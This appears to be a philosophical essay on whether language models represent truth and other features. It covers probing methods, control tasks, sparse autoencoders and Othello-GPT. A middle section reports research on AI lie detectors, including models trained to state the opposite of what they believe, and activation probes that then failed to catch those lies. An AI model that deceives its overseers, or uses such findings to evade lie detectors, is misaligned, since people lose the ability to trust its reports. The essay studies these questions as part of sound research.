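A probe's good score may be due largely to the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might get tag 37 in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Random tags have no pattern, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag.

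| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task but differ greatly in how much they can memorize. Comparing these scores with those on a control task, which tests memorization, can also change which part of a model looks most interesting. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate about parts of speech than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but the gap between its real and control accuracy was larger (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because each word's identity is easier to read from it. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses a related worry by measuring how much a probe can extract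 from the activations beyond what it could get from a baseline.

If the list of random tags is part of the fixed background, ELMo's activations carry information about the tags on Dretske's 1981 definition, because whatever indicates the word "cat" also indicates a word with tag 37. But nobody had written the list when ELMo was trained, so it would be absurd to say that ELMo represents the tags. Representation must therefore require something more than information, and the obvious candidate is that the model uses the information.

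### True, or only widely believed

Before asking about use, we need to know which feature a probe has found. Suppose that every true statement in the training data is also widely believed, and every false one is widely disbelieved. This could easily happen by accident, because people who make lists of clear truths tend to choose ones that nobody disputes. The probe gets 95% of new statements from the same source right. The experimenter then writes 400 statements of a different kind:

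| Test statements | Probe fires | Probe stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 true but disbelieved | 30 | 170 |
| 200 false but believed | 170 | 30 |

The probe's output matches the truth for 60 of the 400 statements (15%) and popular belief for 340 (85%). So it tracks popular belief, or something correlated with it, such as how often people write statements like these.

More data of the original kind could not have shown this. Each original statement is either both true and believed or neither, so a probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks belief should give the same answer. For any set of results *D* on such statements,

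$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{the probe tracks truth})}{P(D \mid \text{the probe tracks belief})} = 1$$

(assuming that both probes would be equally accurate). The ratio is 1 for one statement and still 1 for a million.

A random sample of ordinary statements would help only a little. Suppose that truth and popular belief differ on 2% of them. Out of 10,000 statements, the probe would be right on about 95% of the 9,800 where they agree and 15% of the 200 where they differ, for an overall score of 93.4%. A probe that tracked truth with 95% accuracy everywhere would score 95%. Few people would notice a gap of 1.6 points, whereas on the 400 special statements the two probes would score 15% and 95%.

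The experiment doesn't rule out that the model has a state that tracks truth. A different pattern in the same activations might track it, and a probe trained on all four kinds of statement might find that pattern.

### Tests of truth probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list many properties that a supposed truth probe might detect instead, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "true and contains no negation". They tested the last possibility on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. Probes trained on six other topics, such as animals and cities, classified scientific statements with an accuracy of .826. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the figure was .408, which is worse than tossing a coin. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies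 to the training data raised it only to .526. (These figures are for the model's last layer. Two slightly earlier layers gave similar results.)

A probe unaffected by the word "not" would classify a sentence and its negation the same way, so its accuracy would fall from .826 to about .174 on the negated sentences. The real probes' accuracy was between .174 and chance, so they seem to have responded to negation, but not as a truth detector should.

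Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method from Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and requires only that the probe's two probabilities add up to about 1 and are not both close to .5. In the last layer of LLaMA, the probe gave an average probability of .968 to statements without a negation and .035 to statements with one. It had met both requirements by detecting the word "not", and its accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was .552. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem is general and that coherence is not enough to make a probe a truth probe, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it isn't.

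*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation of the failure on negated statements. It reports two directions in the activations. One points from false to true for all statements. The other points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. With invented values:

| Statement | General direction | Direction that depends on negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
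| True, affirmative | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, negated | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| False, negated | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Training a probe only on affirmative statements gives no basis for choosing between the two directions. A probe that adds them together separates affirmative statements perfectly but doesn't separate negated ones at all. A probe trained on negated statements as well can isolate the general direction. The earlier failure therefore came partly from choosing the wrong state.

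*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion, hypothesizing that success depends more on the model than on the probe. It takes probes trained on affirmative statements from six topics and tests them on the corresponding negated statements, using Llama models of several sizes. But its standard of success is low, since a probe passes if it ranks a random true statement above a random false one more than half the time.

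By 2026 researchers were deliberately building twin cases. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered questions both as a helpful assistant and in one of 15 roles, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician, whose beliefs conflict with the facts. Every false answer therefore came with an instruction to play someone who is wrong, so the instruction alone was enough to identify it. To remove this clue, the researchers made a second version in which the true answers also followed the role-playing instruction, as if the model had given them in that role. Many of eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception did badly, especially on the second version.

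To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues made three more datasets, each of which sets truth against a rival:

- In one, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so that the model is more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- In another, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the third, the model must put the answer to "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets, and the false answer, 11, in square ones.

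Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these three tests. Many strongly tracked whether an answer was likely or whether it followed instructions. A new linear probe, whose training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three tests and did best overall.

This is good evidence against three rival interpretations, but it doesn't rule out another important one, that the new probe tracks only what the assistant would normally say. The researchers kept only questions that the model, as a helpful assistant, answered correctly. This was sensible, since they wanted to know whether a probe can recover something the model knows while it plays a role. But it means that the assistant's usual opinion matches the truth on every question in the data, so the tests can't show which of the two the probe tracks.

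A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the feature that matters for a lie detector is the model's belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four lie detectors, including two activation probes. Across 31 models of very different sizes, all four detected instructed lies better in more capable models. But on models that the researchers had trained to say the opposite of what they verifiably believed, every detector that used activations or word probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the model's written reasoning stayed strong, averaging .82 across lies and honest statements. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to their own procedure, which favored beliefs that show up in written reasoning. They had to use one indicator of belief to test others, and the detector most similar to that indicator did best.

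A detector that catches every lie may also respond to other things. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that researchers often test detectors on data closely related to the training data. Such tests measure sensitivity (how many lies the detector catches) more than specificity (how rarely it responds to anything else).

### Harding's three criteria

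Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. These are meant as building blocks that different theories can adapt rather than as a strict definition. Each has a test:

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe and try it on new inputs |
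| Use | Remove the information from the activations and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | Correct the activations on an input that the model gets wrong and see whether the output improves |

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the need for the second criterion with an uncle who is always wrong about whether the stock market will rise or fall. His nephew can forecast the market accurately by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the reversed predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares based on the original ones. Similarly, a probe might get the right answers from activations that the model uses quite differently.

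To test whether a model uses information about grammatical number, we can give it the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us" and ask for the missing verb. A good model gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it does so because its activations represent the subject as singular, then removing the information about number should make the two verbs about equally likely. A change of tense, such as from "is" to "was", might make the answer worse, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had used information about number.

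Testing the third criterion requires a case in which the model makes a mistake. Harding imagines that BERT, another language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT treating "waltzes" as a verb. We can test this explanation by changing the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activations misrepresented the word. We can also run the test in reverse, by changing correct activations to encode a wrong value and checking whether the model makes the corresponding error.

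We could not tell from information alone that anything had gone wrong. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who puts on glasses that flip the image and reaches left for an object on her right. Her visual states still depend on where things are, and a decoder trained on them could recover the positions as accurately as before. The mistake lies in how the rest of her brain uses those states.

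These tests rely on changing one thing at a time, which is difficult because the same activations may carry information about number, tense and grammatical structure, so an attempt to erase one may damage the others. A popular method trains a linear probe for a property, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this until no linear probe works. Harding notes that a nonlinear probe may still find the information, and that the method may also remove information about other properties. If two properties are so closely connected in the training data that no intervention can separate them, she is willing to say there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

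Not everyone accepts all three criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers misrepresentation redundant for its purposes, and instead requires that a model's beliefs be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. It also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, which makes claims about what a model represents less general. This second objection seems fair. If the same activations help a model translate a sentence and summarize it, it would be odd to treat the two findings as unrelated.

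### A board the model never saw

The best-known intervention of this kind was on Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model received only the names of squares, never a board, and learned to predict legal moves. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this example to show why probes matter to informational theories of representation.

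Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty or held a black or white disc. Nonlinear probes did this well, and linear ones did much worse. They then changed the activations until the probe's output for one square switched to the other color. The model's predictions shifted toward moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could produce that board. So the model apparently used the information, and a false value in the activations caused the error one would expect if the model misrepresented the board.

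The earlier linear probes failed because the researchers asked about the wrong feature. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked if the labels were "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent) instead of "black" and "white". A black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so a state that indicates "mine" occurs with black discs on some turns and white discs on others. A black disc is not necessary for the state. But once we hold fixed whose turn it is, we can tell the disc's color from the state, much as Dretske's chess player could tell where the knight was from the news about one square.

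### Features without labels

With a probe, the researcher chooses the feature first. A *sparse autoencoder* starts from the activations instead. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of fixed patterns $d_i$, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Most of the strengths $f_i$ are 0 for any given word. Engineers call these patterns "features", which is confusing here because in indicator semantics a pattern being active is a *state*. People name a pattern by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

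In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined a pattern that responded to Arabic script in a small language model. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the text but 81% of the places where the pattern was active. Text was therefore more than 600 times as likely to be Arabic where the pattern was active, a gain of about 9.3 bits, yet about one in five activations was a false positive. The false positives were mostly weak activations, so counting only strong activations as the state almost eliminates them but misses more of the Arabic text.

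Misses are harder to spot, because someone who looks only at texts that activate a pattern will never see one. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues looked for misses in patterns that seemed to respond to any word beginning with a certain letter. A pattern for words beginning with "s" might stay inactive on "short" because a more specific pattern for that word was active instead. The necessary-condition account permits these misses, but they mean that switching off one pattern may not remove a piece of information from a model. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists common assumptions that may be false, including that a concept has a single representation in a model and that a representation stays the same in every context.

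### What each account would require

On the necessary-condition account, activations carry the information that a statement is true only if they never occur with a false statement within a stated range of inputs. The invented probe fails this condition because it fired on 170 false statements. Its firing doesn't carry the information that a statement is widely believed either, because it fired on 30 statements that were not widely believed.

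Researchers usually can't test a model on every input in a range, but they can if the range is small enough. For example, there are a million ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 999. A computer can run a model on all of them and establish whether a certain state ever occurs when the sum is even. No experimenter could do this with a brain, because it would tire and change during the testing.

The graded accounts require only that the state change the probability of the feature. Among the 400 special statements, the probe's firing raises the probability that a statement is believed from .5 to .85 and lowers the probability that it is true from .5 to .15. Among the original statements, it raises both. The same firing can therefore be evidence for truth in one range of inputs and against it in another, so these accounts also have to specify the range.

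Neither account requires knowledge of how the model came to be as it is. Functional theories do, because they hold that a state represents truth only if its function is to indicate truth.

### Can training supply a function?

In Shea's view, natural selection and learning both stabilize useful behavior, and internal states can represent things in the service of such behavior. Training looks like a similar process, because it repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. A state may therefore come to influence the output because it carried useful information. This closely resembles Dretske's account of the rat that learns to press a bar when a light is on.

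Some machines are literally produced by selection. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) used a genetic algorithm, which copies the more successful networks with random changes, to evolve networks that catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each network had four sensors with a blind spot in the middle. Most sensor readings could come from either size of block, so a network did better if it kept track of earlier readings. They measured how much information about the blocks the network's internal states carried beyond what was already in its sensors, and found that it increased as the networks evolved. This shows that selection favored networks with more information, but showing that carrying the information became the function of any particular state takes a further argument.

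The function of a state in a language model is less clear. Harding observes that the designers of these models write down exactly what training rewards, which nobody did for the frog. But a model first learns to predict text and is then trained further for other purposes, and it can also pick up a new task from examples in its instructions without any change to its weights. A state might have one function after the first stage of training and another after the second.

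Training may also reward a state for indicating popular belief rather than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann think that keeping track of the truth could help a model predict text, and for most subjects this is plausible. But where the truth and popular belief differ, most people write what they believe, so a state that indicated belief would predict their words better. Later training that rewards answers people judge to be true has a similar bias. Where truth and popular belief never differ in the training data, training doesn't favor indicating one over the other, just as the frog's pond didn't favor detecting flies over detecting small, dark, moving things.

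Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, makes a more basic objection. Wu argues that theories which appeal to learning or function explain how a system gets new representations only by assuming that it is already organized to represent, and cites Dretske's learning period as an example. There is a partial answer in the case of machines. The rule that changes each weight mentions only activations, weights and a measure of error:

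$$\Delta w = -\alpha\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *L* is the error and α controls the size of each step. The rule can be applied without assuming that an activation already means anything. But Wu also requires that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organization, not only in an observer's judgment. A rat that presses the bar and gets no food stays hungry, whereas the model's measure of error belongs to the training procedure, and after training the model may contain nothing that registers a mistake. Anyone who accepts Wu's requirement will therefore think the model's states are more like the readings of a fuel gauge, which misrepresent only because people use them.

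### Copies

Researchers can save a model at many stages of training and check whether a state indicated a feature before the state began to affect the output, as Dretske's 1988 theory requires. They can also train again from the same initial weights with different data. If one copy learns from text in which truth and popular belief always agree, and another from text in which they often differ, any difference between the copies shows what the cases of disagreement contributed. Researchers can't rerun a child's learning in this way to settle whether she had learned about dogs or about dogs and foxes.

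A finished model is also easy to copy, which makes a mechanical Swampman possible. Suppose a faulty computer fills its memory with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained model. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both. On a functional theory, only the trained model would have representations, so no experiment on the activations could confirm or refute that theory. But people make ordinary copies of a model because it works, so the copy's states could inherit their functions, as a newborn animal's heart does.

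Twin environments are easy to arrange for a model. Two copies of a model might monitor different rooms, and each might receive the text "12°C" from its room's thermometer. Their activations would be identical, but one copy would have information about the first room and the other about the second. If someone swapped the thermometers' cables while both still read 12°C, each copy would have information about the other room, with no change in its activations.
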